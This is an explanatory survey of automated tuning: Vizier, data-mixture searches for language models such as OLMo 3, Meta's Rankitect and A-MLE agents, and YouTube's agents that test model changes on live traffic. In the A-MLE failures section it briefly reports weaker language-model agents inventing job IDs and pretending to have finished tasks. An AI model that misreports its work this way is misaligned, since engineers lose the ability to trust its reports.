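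Vizier can also stop weak trials early. One rule ends a trial if its best score so far is below the median of completed trials' average scores up to the same point. In several tests, this rule made random search two to three times faster, and the search still found the best trial. Another rule, which predicts a trial's final score from its learning curve, saved about half the computing time with similar results.

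Some models are so expensive to train that engineers can run only a few trials, but they tune the same model year after year. Vizier can use results from earlier studies to guide new ones. Golovin and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with ten settings and six trials per study. After 30 studies, the gap between Vizier's result and the best possible score was 37% of the gap for random search. On similar functions, random search with twice as many trials could compete with Bayesian optimisation only when there were more than about 16 settings.

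By 2024, Vizier had tuned more than 70 million objectives. Song, Perel and colleagues (2022) report in *Open Source Vizier* that it has thousands of monthly users and that its studies range from tens to millions of trials. In a Google announcement also titled *Open Source Vizier*, Song and Lee (2023) list Search, advertising and YouTube among the products it has tuned, and say that researchers also use it to run architecture searches. Vizier can also tune things other than software, and one study used it to adjust the ingredients of a chocolate chip cookie based on scores from visitors to Google's cafés.

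Golovin and colleagues credit Vizier with improving products for over a billion people but give no figures for the improvement. The public record shows how widely Google uses the service, but not how much it improved Google's models. Some newer tools, such as LLMTuna in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), keep the same cycle but use a language model to propose each trial.

### From tiny models to a data mixture

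Developers of a large language model cannot repeat the full training run for every data mixture they want to compare. *RegMix* (2024) treats the problem as regression, which means fitting a formula to measurements. The method has four steps:

1. Train many tiny models, each on a different random mixture.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the loss from the shares of the mixture.
3. Find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.
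4. Train the large model on that mixture.

Suppose there are only two sources, web text and code, and two tests. Four tiny models give these invented results:

| Share of code | Loss on knowledge questions | Loss on coding tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.822 | 0.802 | 0.812 |
| 30% | 0.882 | 0.581 | 0.731 |
| 60% | 1.032 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 80% | 1.195 | 0.424 | 0.810 |

If c is the share of code, these formulas fit the results:

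knowledge loss = 0.70 + 0.10·exp(2c)

coding loss = 0.40 + 0.60·exp(−4c)

More code raises the first loss and lowers the second. Their predicted average is lowest, at 0.722, when c = 0.41. The large model would therefore train on 41% code, a mixture none of the tiny models used.

The supply of data may rule this out. Suppose the large model needs 1,000 billion tokens, only 50 billion tokens of code exist, and the developers don't want to repeat any text more than four times. Code can then make up at most 4 × 50 / 1,000 = 20% of the mixture. The average loss is still falling as the share of code reaches 20%, so the best permitted mixture has 20% code and a predicted loss of 0.759. The developers' limit on repetition has halved the share of code.

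### The data mixture of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used this method for OLMo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes tiny models of 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Ai2 trained about five times as many of these models as there were data categories, so a search over 24 web topics needs about 120. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so 120 of these runs take about 0.03% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model's main training stage.

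Models this small do little better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests, so the researchers measured bits per byte, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if the model would not choose that answer. They fitted a separate formula to each test and minimised the average predicted bits per byte. They also capped the repetition of each category at about four to seven times.

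The data kept changing while the team worked, and repeating the whole search after every change would have taken a lot of compute. So the researchers froze the shares they had already found, treated the frozen mixture as a single source, and searched only over what was new. The first of three rounds covered web topics and the overall balance of sources, the second covered programming languages, and the third covered the topics of academic PDFs, which arrived late. For the second round, they fixed the mixture at 75% web text and 25% code, so the search could change only each language's share of the code.

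In *Olmix*, a paper on the mixing method, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut over five changes to the data. It achieved 95% of the improvement from searching again after each change, with 74% fewer tiny models.

The final mixture differs considerably from the available data:

| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training mixture | Average uses of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
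| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Among web pages, the search gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. Ettinger and colleagues tested this mix on models with one billion parameters. Compared with the natural proportions, it lowered the average across 54 tests by 0.056 bits per byte. The largest improvement on a single test was 0.209. Results worsened on 13 tests, but never by more than 0.035. Natural proportions are an easy baseline to beat, since they reflect what people publish online. The comparison also does not show how much the 32-billion-parameter model gained.

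The resulting mixture also depends on the choice of tests. When the researchers scored the tiny models on just one skill (question answering, mathematics or coding), they got a different mixture for each, which favoured that skill.

People also chose the sources and wrote the filters that removed most of the raw web text. They decided to repeat the best pages up to seven times and discard the worst, because the mixture search did not account for differences in quality within a topic.

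The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and people chose the mixture themselves. To test a dataset, they typically continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text instead. They tested 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 such tests and chose five.

### CLIMB and the choice of formula

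NVIDIA's method needs no ready-made categories. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents had similar lists. An algorithm sorted the documents into 1,000 clusters, and the researchers removed the low-quality ones and merged the rest into about 20.

CLIMB then searches in three rounds, whereas RegMix trains all its tiny models at once. In the main experiment, the researchers first trained small models on 64 mixtures and fitted a predictor made of many decision trees to the results. They tried 32 mixtures in the second round, drawn from those with the best predictions, and 16 in the third, refitting the predictor to all the results after each round. Searching in rounds concentrates the measurements on promising mixtures, much as Bayesian optimisation does.

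Diao and colleagues compared the methods by training a one-billion-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens. Average accuracy on six tests was 60.4% with CLIMB's mixture, 59.4% with RegMix's and 57.9% with a random one. CLIMB had tuned its mixture on practice questions from three of the six tests. Its lead over RegMix averaged 1.2 points on those three and 0.9 on the others, so most of the benefit carried over to tests it hadn't been tuned on. Doubling the number of mixtures tried raised CLIMB's average accuracy to 61.1%.

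Researchers disagree about which formula to fit. RegMix and CLIMB use decision trees, while Chen and colleagues prefer the exponential formula in the two-source example. They found that the best choice depends on the number of tiny models. With 24 categories, the exponential formula was the most accurate from about 75 models upwards, while decision trees needed more than 118 to fit well. Earlier papers used different numbers of models, which may explain why they recommended different formulas.

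Chen and colleagues also found that the mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one for a larger model. A search for the lowest prediction tends to pick mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the natural proportions improved the real result, even though it made the predicted one worse.

### Whether the best mixture changes with size and later training

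The method assumes that a mixture suited to a tiny model also suits a large one, much as architecture searches assume that small-scale rankings hold at full size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that few studies have tested this and cites a proof that the best balance between factual and web text can shift considerably with size.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found evidence of such a shift. They trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. On mathematics, going from small to large reduced the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. On knowledge text, the ratio was 4.3. The two ratios would be similar if extra size helped both kinds of data in the same way. Their formula therefore includes the model's size, M:

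loss = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the i-th kind of content, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. The best mixture depends on M unless all the β are equal, in which case a larger M shrinks every term by the same factor. Li and colleagues fitted the formula on mixture-of-experts models of up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose data for one with 55 billion. Benchmark results were up to 3% better than with earlier methods, and the search took half as much compute. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar result at a smaller scale, where a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model beat the one that was best at 200 million.

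In other experiments, mixtures transferred well from smaller to larger models. *Domain2Vec* (2025) compared mixtures of two sources and found almost the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. However, it varied the shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so the test could not detect a small shift in the best mixture. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model. The larger model was only twice the size, and a better mixture for it may still exist.

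These findings are compatible, because the best mixture can move without changing the ranking much. A moderate shift may also have little effect on the loss. In the two-source example, using 30% code instead of the ideal 41% raises the average loss by only 0.01.

The most relevant evidence for OLMo 3 comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared tiny models with one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.90 when the tiny models had 30 million parameters, the size Ai2 used, but only 0.73 when they had one million. This supports Ai2's choice for models of up to one billion parameters, but the largest OLMo 3 model is 32 times that size.

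Later training can change the best mixture too. Diao and colleagues found that a model already trained on 10 trillion tokens did best when a few clusters made up most of the new data, while training from scratch required a more even mixture. Ai2's tiny models had no midtraining, so Ai2 could not tell from the search whether a skill was worth teaching early or could wait for a later stage. Ai2 tested the midtraining data directly, training models on complete candidate mixtures in five rounds and then briefly instruction-training them to see whether the gains lasted.

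## Meta's advertising models, from Rankitect to agents

Meta's engineers keep improving the models that rank advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so a search for a better design has to beat a baseline that changes while the search is running. Meta has described two generations of search on these models: a NAS system called Rankitect in 2023 and language-model agents in 2026.

### What an advertising model predicts

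An advertising model estimates how likely a person is to click on an advertisement, or to buy something after seeing it. Meta uses these estimates to choose which advertisement to show. In a simplified auction, one advertiser offers $2 per click and another offers $0.50. If the model predicts click rates of 1% and 5%, a thousand views are worth $20 from the first advertiser and $25 from the second, so the second wins. If the model wrongly predicts 3% for the second, those views appear to be worth $15 and the first advertiser wins. Meta earns less, and people see an advertisement that interests fewer of them.

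Meta measures prediction errors with normalized entropy (NE), for which lower values are better:

NE = L / H, where H = −r·ln(r) − (1 − r)·ln(1 − r).

L is the model's average loss. Each click adds −ln(p) and each view without a click adds −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a click. H is the loss of a model that always predicts the overall click rate, r, so a model with an NE of 1 does no better than that one. If r is 2%, H is 0.098, and a model with an average loss of 0.0784 has an NE of 0.0784/0.098, or 0.80.

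Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rankitect*, treat an NE reduction of 0.10% as significant. In the example, that would take NE from 0.80 to 0.7992. Such small gains matter because Meta's apps earned $55 billion from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*. A change that raised this revenue by 0.1% would bring in an extra $55 million a quarter. NE does not convert into revenue at a fixed rate, so Meta also runs A/B tests, live experiments that give randomly chosen users the old or the new model and compare the outcomes.

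A more accurate model can still be a bad choice if it needs too much computation. In a post about its newest advertising models, Meta (2026) says it must balance their growing complexity against the fast responses and low costs needed to serve billions of people. *Drs.NAS* (Wang and Jiao, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that recommendation models accounted for over 70% of the computing cycles used to run AI models in Meta's data centres.

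### Rankitect's blocks and search methods

The inputs to an advertising model are plain numbers and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent things such as an advertisement or a category. Rankitect searches for the layers that combine these inputs into a prediction. It builds them from five simple blocks:

- A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs.
- An embedding layer mixes several embeddings into a new set.
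- A dot-product block multiplies embeddings in pairs, which measures how similar they are.
- A gating block uses one input as a gate for another, as in SwiGLU.
- A sum block adds two inputs together.

At each position, the search chooses a block and its inputs, as well as a width if the block is one of the first three types. Wen and colleagues contrast this with Google's H2O-NAS, which they describe as a search over layer and embedding sizes.

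The space holds 2.8 × 10¹¹⁴ models. Wen and colleagues say it has almost no bias towards the production model, the one in use at the time, but they built it from that model's layers. They shuffled the order of the layers, duplicated some and added alternatives at every position. Each position could connect only to those 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 places earlier. They also tuned the random sampling so that the candidates' size and computation were spread around those of the production model.

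The researchers tried three search methods. The first trained 5,000 candidates separately, each on 3 billion examples, while a real advertising model trains on more than 50 billion. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a candidate's NE from its design and used it to choose what to try next. They then trained the best 100 candidates for longer, dropping the weaker ones until four remained. To check whether short runs predicted the results of longer ones, they had trained 60 random models on 28 billion examples. The rankings from the short and long runs had a Kendall correlation of about 0.8, which means the short runs put roughly one pair of models in ten in the wrong order.

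The second method trains a supernet together with a controller, as Google's TuNAS does. The third replaces the controller with adjustable shares, as DARTS does. Neither could learn which blocks to connect, so the researchers let them choose only the type of block at each position. Both found models with a lower NE than the first method had, but these models needed more computation. On 64 GPUs, their searches took 1.45 days, compared with 209.5 days for the first method, partly because their task was easier.

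The method with adjustable shares gave the best results overall, but Meta kept the one with a controller, which needed less memory and less tuning and could optimise goals that do not vary smoothly.

### Cancelling noise with a second model

A supernet search scores a different candidate on each batch of data, and some batches are harder to predict than others. People's behaviour also shifts over time, so a score from Monday may not be comparable with one from Friday. Rankitect deals with this by training a fixed baseline model alongside the supernet, on the same batches. The reward depends on the difference between the two:

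relative NE = (candidate's NE − baseline's NE) / baseline's NE.

Suppose candidate A has an NE of 0.836 on a hard batch, where the baseline has 0.840. Candidate B has 0.762 on an easy batch, where the baseline has 0.760. B looks much better by raw NE, but by relative NE, A is 0.48% better than the baseline and B is 0.26% worse. In the researchers' tests, a controller that learned from relative NE consistently picked better models than one that learned from raw NE. The second model added little computation because it was much smaller than the supernet.

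The controller also learned slowly. If it updates after every 100 candidates, a million training steps give it only 10,000 updates. Wen and colleagues therefore stored and reused old scores, which gave 50 times as many updates for about the same computing time. They adjusted the weight of each old score according to how likely the current controller was to pick that candidate again.

### Competing with engineers

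A co-trained baseline corrects for changes in the data but not for progress by engineers. Suppose a search takes two months and finds a model that is 0.10% better than the one it started from. If engineers have meanwhile improved their model by 0.08%, the new model is only about 0.02% better than theirs. The real advantage may be smaller, because the engineers' changes may not work in the new architecture.

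This happened to Rankitect. While Wen and colleagues were developing it, other engineers at Meta invented DHEN, a design that stacks layers, each combining several ways of mixing the inputs. DHEN reached a lower NE than Rankitect's four finalists but used more computation. To compete with DHEN, Wen and colleagues scaled up and merged their own models. These larger models offered about the same trade-off between NE and computation as DHEN, at sizes DHEN did not cover.

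They then used DHEN itself as the search space, keeping the engineers' layout and changing only the widths. A four-layer version has 93 widths with nine options each, or about 10⁸⁹ combinations. The table compares the results. Wen and colleagues give computation in multiples of an unstated unit, and the original production model used 5 units.

| Searched model | Compared with | Change in NE | Computation | Search cost in GPU-hours |
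|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the five blocks | production click model | up to −0.10% | 14.5 to 24 | about 322,000 |
| DHEN with searched widths | engineers' newer click model | just over −0.02% | 31.2, compared with 31.3 | 6,144 |
| Smaller DHEN with searched widths | production conversion model | −0.28% | 2.6 | 3,072 |
| Design from Meta's existing AutoML tool | production conversion model | −0.35% | 3.14 | 25,600 |

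The second row compares Rankitect with engineers most directly, since both models use almost the same computation. Rankitect's model did better by about a fifth of the margin that its developers consider significant, and the gap was still growing as training continued. In the conversion test, Meta's existing AutoML tool found a more accurate model, but its search took over eight times as much computing. That model also exceeded the product's limit on computation, so Meta put Rankitect's into a live A/B test, where it did significantly better than the production model. Wen and colleagues do not give the size of the gain.

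Meta also tried two of the searched designs in three other products without searching again. The larger design lowered NE by 0.17% to 0.25% but needed 7% to 23% more computation. The smaller one cut computation by 32% to 40%. It improved NE in two products and made it 0.04% worse in the third.

Tight schedules left little time for such searches. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML for Large Capacity Modeling of Meta's Ranking Systems*, aimed to beat human designs with about 100 trained candidates. They searched over 18 decisions about a DHEN model, including its learning rate, and stopped training early. To avoid favouring models that learn fast and then level off, they fitted a straight line to the end of each learning curve and extended it:

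predicted NE change = latest NE change + slope × extra data.

For example, one candidate is 0.11% better than the baseline after 11 billion examples, but its lead is shrinking by 0.001 percentage points per billion examples. Another is only 0.10% better, but its lead is growing by 0.002 points per billion. If these trends continue for another 10 billion examples, the first will lead the baseline by 0.10% and the second by 0.12%. On real models, this correction raised the Kendall correlation with full training from 0.77 to 0.87, which cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 12% to 7%.

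One resulting Instagram model matched the NE of a human-tuned version and handled 25% more queries per second. Another had a lower NE but handled 8% fewer queries per second, and it beat the production model in a 12-day A/B test. The biggest improvement over a human-tuned model, 0.09 percentage points, came with a 21.5% drop in speed. In a comparison with 150 trials per method, Yin and colleagues' method lowered NE by 0.093%, Bayesian optimisation by 0.082% and random search by 0.064%, about two-thirds of the best result.

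Wang and Jiao conclude from Rankitect that such a search is a recurring expense, because each result goes out of date as engineers improve the baseline. Their method scores designs with seven quick calculations on untrained networks and finishes in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. They tested it on public datasets, where no engineers were improving the baseline.

### The Ranking Engineer Agent

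Rankitect automated the choice of a design, but engineers still had to define the search space, fix failed jobs and interpret the results. In March 2026 Meta announced the Ranking Engineer Agent (REA), a language-model agent that automates much of this work. It has two main parts.

The planner works with an engineer to write an experiment plan. Its ideas come from a database of past experiments and from a research agent that studies the current model and proposes changes. A plan usually tests individual ideas in parallel, combines the promising ones, and then uses the remaining compute to improve the best candidates. Before anything runs, the agent estimates the GPU compute needed and an engineer approves it.

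The executor carries out the plan. Training can take days, so the agent shuts down after launching a job, and a background system restarts it with its saved notes when the job ends. If a job fails, the agent consults a list of common problems. It may, for instance, drop a candidate that ran out of memory, or fix a fault in the computing system and continue. The results go into the database for the next plan. The agent can work only on the code for advertising models, and it pauses or stops when it reaches the approved budget. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) introduces a companion agent that writes the low-level code for running the models on different chips.

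Meta's main claim is that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models. Meta does not define accuracy or identify the baseline approaches. A literal doubling is implausible for mature models in which engineers count a 0.1% improvement as significant. More likely, the improvements made with the agent were twice as large as those made by other means. If engineers had lowered a model's NE by 0.1% and the agent by 0.2%, the gain would have doubled but the model would have changed very little. Without the underlying figures, readers cannot compare the claim with Rankitect's results.

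The second claim is that three engineers covered eight models, where Meta had previously needed two engineers per model. That is 5.3 times as many models per engineer, close to the fivefold increase Meta reports for early users, who went from one proposal to five in the same time. These were proposals to launch improvements, and Meta does not say how many it launched or how much they improved the advertising business.

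Output across the whole company had grown much less. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) quotes Meta's finance chief as saying in January that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. Both figures can be right, since REA's first users were a small group doing work that suits an agent.

### A-MLE and its four checkpoints

The fullest technical account of this work is Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, which appeared in September. Nineteen of the 29 people whom Meta credits for REA are among its authors, and the two systems work in similar ways. A-MLE divides the work into five stages:

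1. Hypothesis generation: the agent reads the model's settings, results and history, and proposes techniques to try.
2. Exploration strategy: it decides which experiments to run, and in what order, within the budget.
3. Experiment execution: it edits a separate copy of the code, runs a brief test, and launches and monitors the training job.
4. Result analysis: it checks whether a gain is statistically significant and looks for groups of users or advertisements where results got worse.
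5. Shared knowledge: it records what worked and what failed in text files that later sessions on other models can use.

An engineer steps in at four points. After hypothesis generation, the engineer approves an idea or substitutes another. The engineer next confirms the experiments and the computing budget, then checks the results and statistics before the agent writes a proposal. Finally, the engineer revises the proposal and sends it through Meta's normal review.

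Gao and colleagues first tested whether A-MLE could answer questions about Meta's systems and perform single steps on them, such as changing a training setting. It got 68% right. A general machine-learning agent with tools but no knowledge of advertising models got 16%, and a language model without such tools got 8%. As expected, these scores show that an agent needs access to a company's tools and documentation to handle questions about its internal systems, but they do not measure how well the agent designs models.

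The main test of that used a lightweight experimental model that predicts a quantity rather than a click. Enlarging its architecture based on a single idea reduced its error by 0.44%, and several rounds of architecture experiments reduced it by 0.58%. When the agent combined architecture changes with ways to make training more efficient, error fell by 2.56% and training speed rose slightly. All three error figures come from stored data, not live users. They also measure a different kind of error from NE, so the 2.56% does not mean that A-MLE beat Rankitect.

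#### Comparing language models

The researchers also tested the agent with different language models, keeping its tools and instructions the same. On tasks with several steps, such as launching jobs, waiting for them and comparing the results, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later versions completed over 90% of the work. The other models could not run the process at all. Some made up job IDs, and some did not wait for jobs to finish.

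Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 tried bolder changes than Claude Sonnet in open-ended searches. Under stressful, competitive instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 found the largest improvement of any model tested, while GPT-5 made more cautious changes and lost most of its earlier gains. Results that change this much with the wording of the instructions are a poor basis for choosing a language model, and newer models may respond differently.

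Gao and colleagues conclude that an agent's reliability depends more on the surrounding software than on the language model. Their comparison supports this only for models above a certain level of capability, because the same software did not help the weaker ones.

#### Carrying known techniques to other models

A-MLE's best results came from techniques that had already worked elsewhere at Meta. Engineers maintain dozens of advertising models, and an improvement to one may take a long time to reach the others because each has its own data and code. To improve a model, the agent searches its records for similar ones and suggests techniques that helped them.

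Techniques that first train the model on unlabelled data passed human review on most of the models where the agent tried them, as did techniques that add new embeddings to the model's inputs. Results were mixed for changes to the optimizer or loss, for a newer type of layer and for larger architectures. The agent did worst on models that engineers had recently changed, because its ideas suited the earlier version.

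Meta has since reported savings from the same approach. According to EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026), agents cut the median computation needed to adapt a technique to a model by three quarters, and engineers could handle three times as many adaptations. The computation figure covers only selected pairs of models and techniques.

#### Failures and missing figures

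Gao and colleagues list five recurring failures:

- The agent called functions that do not exist. Checks caught these errors before training, but they still wasted computing time.
- An improvement disappeared because engineers had updated the baseline in the meantime.
- The agent mistook a temporary fault in the computing system for a failure of the model, and gave up on a good candidate.
- It recommended a candidate after a single training run, when the usual variation between runs called for another.
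- Weaker language models pretended to have finished tasks, and some models behaved unpredictably under stressful instructions.

The second failure also affected Rankitect. A-MLE compares each result with the current baseline instead of the one in use when the search began, which shows when a gain has disappeared but cannot restore it. However, an agent that finishes in days gives engineers less time to improve the baseline beyond its result than a search that takes months.

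The paper gives no numbers for several of its main claims: that completed experiments per engineer rose by "multiple times", that training jobs succeeded more often, and that reviewers accepted a much higher share of proposals. It also reports no A/B test, whereas *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports A/B testing for similar agents at YouTube.

### A live test on Meta's search suggestions

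Another Meta team has reported a live result, though not for advertising. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, used agents to improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas, chose about seven changes and wrote the code for each. The resulting models trained in parallel, along with a comparison run that measured random variation. A change had to beat this run by at least 0.0005 in the score:

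score = 0.3 × NE for clicks + 0.7 × NE for what people do after the click.

Over 31 days and about 360,000 GPU-hours, the agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. The score fell from 0.661 to 0.639, an improvement of 3.4%. In an A/B test lasting over a week, the new model raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. It also made the page slower to appear, which the score did not measure.

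The number of accepted changes overstates what the agents found. Each of the 325 changes had to improve the score by at least 0.0005, so if the gains had added up, the total would have been at least 0.16, about seven times the actual improvement. Many of the changes must have overlapped, dropped out later or passed by luck. The two most valuable changes adjusted training settings for predicting what people do after a click. The third most valuable added a gate to the attention layers, one of several architectural ideas that the team had not tried but that were already known elsewhere.

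Besides giving approval, engineers guided the search. They replaced the score used in an earlier version of the system because it rewarded easy predictions and did not track results with real users. When the agent failed eight times in a row to improve the optimizer, they steered it towards architecture. They also suggested ideas when progress stalled, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. The agents found their best model well before the end of the campaign, and later rounds did not improve on it.

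## YouTube's recommender and the agents that test changes on live traffic

At YouTube, Google uses agents similar to Meta's A-MLE to rewrite parts of a video-ranking model and test the new versions on some of the site's users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* reports nine changes and the measured effect of each. The agents run on Google's Gemini language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can change the optimizer, the architecture and the reward that the ranking model learns to predict.

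### What the model learns and what YouTube wants

Most of the changes concern the page where people watch a video. The ranking model orders other videos for each person, and YouTube wants an order that keeps people satisfied over the long term. Google sees signs of this only in live use, after days or weeks, and with a lot of random variation.

Engineers therefore train the model on a proxy, the reward, which they calculate from what a person did during a session. The reward can draw on watch time, survey answers and signs that people return. The model learns to predict the reward each ordering will bring. This approach builds on an earlier, human-designed system. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how that system uses predictions of short-term behaviour to choose a list of recommendations for long-term satisfaction.

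Let Φ be the model's configuration, meaning its optimizer, architecture and reward. L is the training loss, M stands for the metrics YouTube measures on live users, and G is a cost such as training time, with a limit C. The problem then has two levels:

lower level: θ̂(Φ) is the set of weights θ that minimises L(θ, Φ)

upper level: find the Φ that maximises the expected value of M(θ̂(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

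NAS has the same nested form, but its outer score comes from validation data and is available as soon as training ends. In YouTube's system, the outer score comes from live users, so each measurement is slow and uses up traffic. Φ also includes the reward, so the outer search can change what the inner search optimizes.

### Two agents and a shared journal

Google uses a fast offline agent to test ideas on stored data and a slow online agent to test the best ones on users. Both agents use the Experiment Journal, a record of every past change with its offline and live results.

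The offline agent runs daily, starting from the previous day's best findings. Its prompt gives the current configuration, the metrics to improve in order of importance, and limits on how far other metrics may move. Engineers can add instructions, such as steering it towards a research area. The prompt also sets how many proposals should explore, refine or innovate. Without this instruction, the agent made only tiny changes, such as proposing a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

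For each proposal, the agent writes a short explanation and a diff, which lists only the lines to change. When Google asked the language model for the whole configuration, it often introduced syntax errors or left out settings that should have stayed the same. Diffs are also short enough for the prompt to hold about 100 past experiments.

The offline agent works in one of three roles:

- The optimizer role changes the optimizer and its settings, trains the resulting models and compares their losses.
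- The architecture role rewrites the code of the network and also compares losses.
- The reward role searches user logs for useful signals, rewrites the reward formula and checks how well the new model's predictions match behaviour such as long watches.

The online agent then repeats five steps:

1. Rank all candidates in the journal by their offline and live results, and select the top K.
2. Train any that are new to the top K.
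3. Give them a share of live traffic.
4. Write the live metrics into the journal.
5. Stop the experiments that have fallen out of the top K.

Suppose K is 3 and candidates A, B and C are live. C does badly, while a new candidate, D, has a very low offline loss. The agent stops C, trains D, puts D on live traffic and leaves A and B running.

### From proposal to launch: the gated layer

The clearest example of a change from the architecture role is a gated layer. With the notation slightly simplified, the code before the change was:

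```
output = layer_norm(relu(dense(relu(dense(inputs, 128)), 128)))
```

The agent replaced it with:

```
shared     = relu(dense(inputs, 128))
value_path = dense(shared, 32)
gate_path  = dense(shared, 32, 'sigmoid')
output     = value_path * gate_path
```

A dense layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, 128 sums in the old code. The old block applied two such layers in a row and then rescaled the result with layer normalisation. The new block keeps the first layer but splits the second into a value path and a gate path. As in SwiGLU, the gate controls how much of each number on the value path passes through. The gate here is a sigmoid. If the value is 2.0, a gate of 0.9 lets 1.8 through, and a gate of 0.1 lets 0.2 through. The network can therefore use a feature in one situation and nearly ignore it in another.

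The new block is also smaller. Apart from the first layer, which is the same in both, the old code has 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights and the new code has 2 × 128 × 32 = 8,192.

The agent had explored hundreds of possible changes before it proposed this one. The gated version lowered the offline loss, so the online agent trained it and tested it on users. The change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% and a watch-page metric by 0.14%. Engineers review such metrics before a launch. In a later launch, the agent replaced the sigmoid with GELU and brought back layer normalisation, which the first version had dropped.

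This idea was not new, though Google calls it a structural discovery. Shazeer had tested gated layers in language models in 2020, and Google's Gemma models use GELU as the gate. The agent picked a known idea that might help this model and wrote the code to add it.

### A new optimizer and shorter training

The ranking model had long used Adagrad, an optimizer that engineers had left alone because tuning it took so much work. The optimizer role switched to RMSprop. Both keep a number s for each weight w and divide the gradient g by its square root:

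w ← w − η·g/√s

Adagrad: s ← s + g², with η = 0.1

RMSprop: s ← 0.95·s + 0.05·g², with η = 0.005

Adagrad's s can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking. If the gradient were always 1, they would fall to 0.005 after 400 updates and 0.001 after 10,000. RMSprop gives old gradients less and less weight, so its steps would settle at 0.005. This may help a model adapt as viewing habits change, although the paper doesn't explain the gain.

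An engineer who uses Vizier has to list the settings to tune, which differ between optimizers. The YouTube team could instead ask the agent for the best optimizer in Keras, a standard programming library.

The agent also cut training time to a quarter and then halved it again by adjusting the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the optimizer's settings. Google says this did not harm its business metrics. The A/B test of the first cut cannot rule out a loss of up to 0.05% on the YouTube-wide metric, about as much as a typical successful change gained.

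### The rewritten reward

The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, where Google does not disclose the three terms. The agent multiplied it by a new factor based on whether a person is actively engaging with content on the site. The published code omits the signal and the constants, but its structure is:

new factor = max(m, 1 − max(0, x)/k)

Here x is the signal, m appears to be a minimum and k sets the scale. If x is zero or missing, the factor is 1 and the reward is unchanged. As x rises, the factor falls until it reaches m, and the reward shrinks with it. With invented values of m = 0.2 and k = 10, an x of 4 gives a factor of 0.6, so a reward of 5 becomes 3. The new factor discounts the reward, presumably for sessions in which people seem less engaged.

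In a separate project, the agent tuned four numerical settings in the reward. It had no offline score and relied entirely on live tests. In two weeks it found values that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the watch-page metric, which engineers had tried and failed to do for several months. Vizier does this kind of task too, but the paper does not compare it with the agent.

### The live results

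The table gives the changes in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. A surface is a part of YouTube that shows recommendations, such as the watch page.

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Surface metric |
|---|---|---|
| **First surface** | | |
| RMSprop | +0.06 [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12 [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] n.s. | +0.06 [−0.02, 0.13] n.s. |
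| Training 2 times faster | +0.01 [−0.03, 0.05] n.s. | +0.09 [0.04, 0.15] |
| Gated layer | +0.06 [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14 [0.08, 0.21] |
| GELU gate and normalisation | −0.02 [−0.05, 0.01] n.s. | +0.12 [0.05, 0.19] |
| New reward factor | +0.05 [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17 [0.13, 0.22] |
| Reward settings | +0.05 [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21 [0.13, 0.29] |
| **Second surface** | | |
| FTRL optimizer | +0.03 [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16 [0.06, 0.26] |
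| Wide & Deep architecture | +0.08 [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10 [0.98, 1.22] |

By far the largest gain, 1.10%, came from Wide & Deep, a design that Google researchers published in 2016. It joins a simple linear model to a deep network. Such a large gain from an old design suggests that engineers had put less work into the second surface's model than into the first's. The result still shows that the agents could adapt to a model with different data and code.

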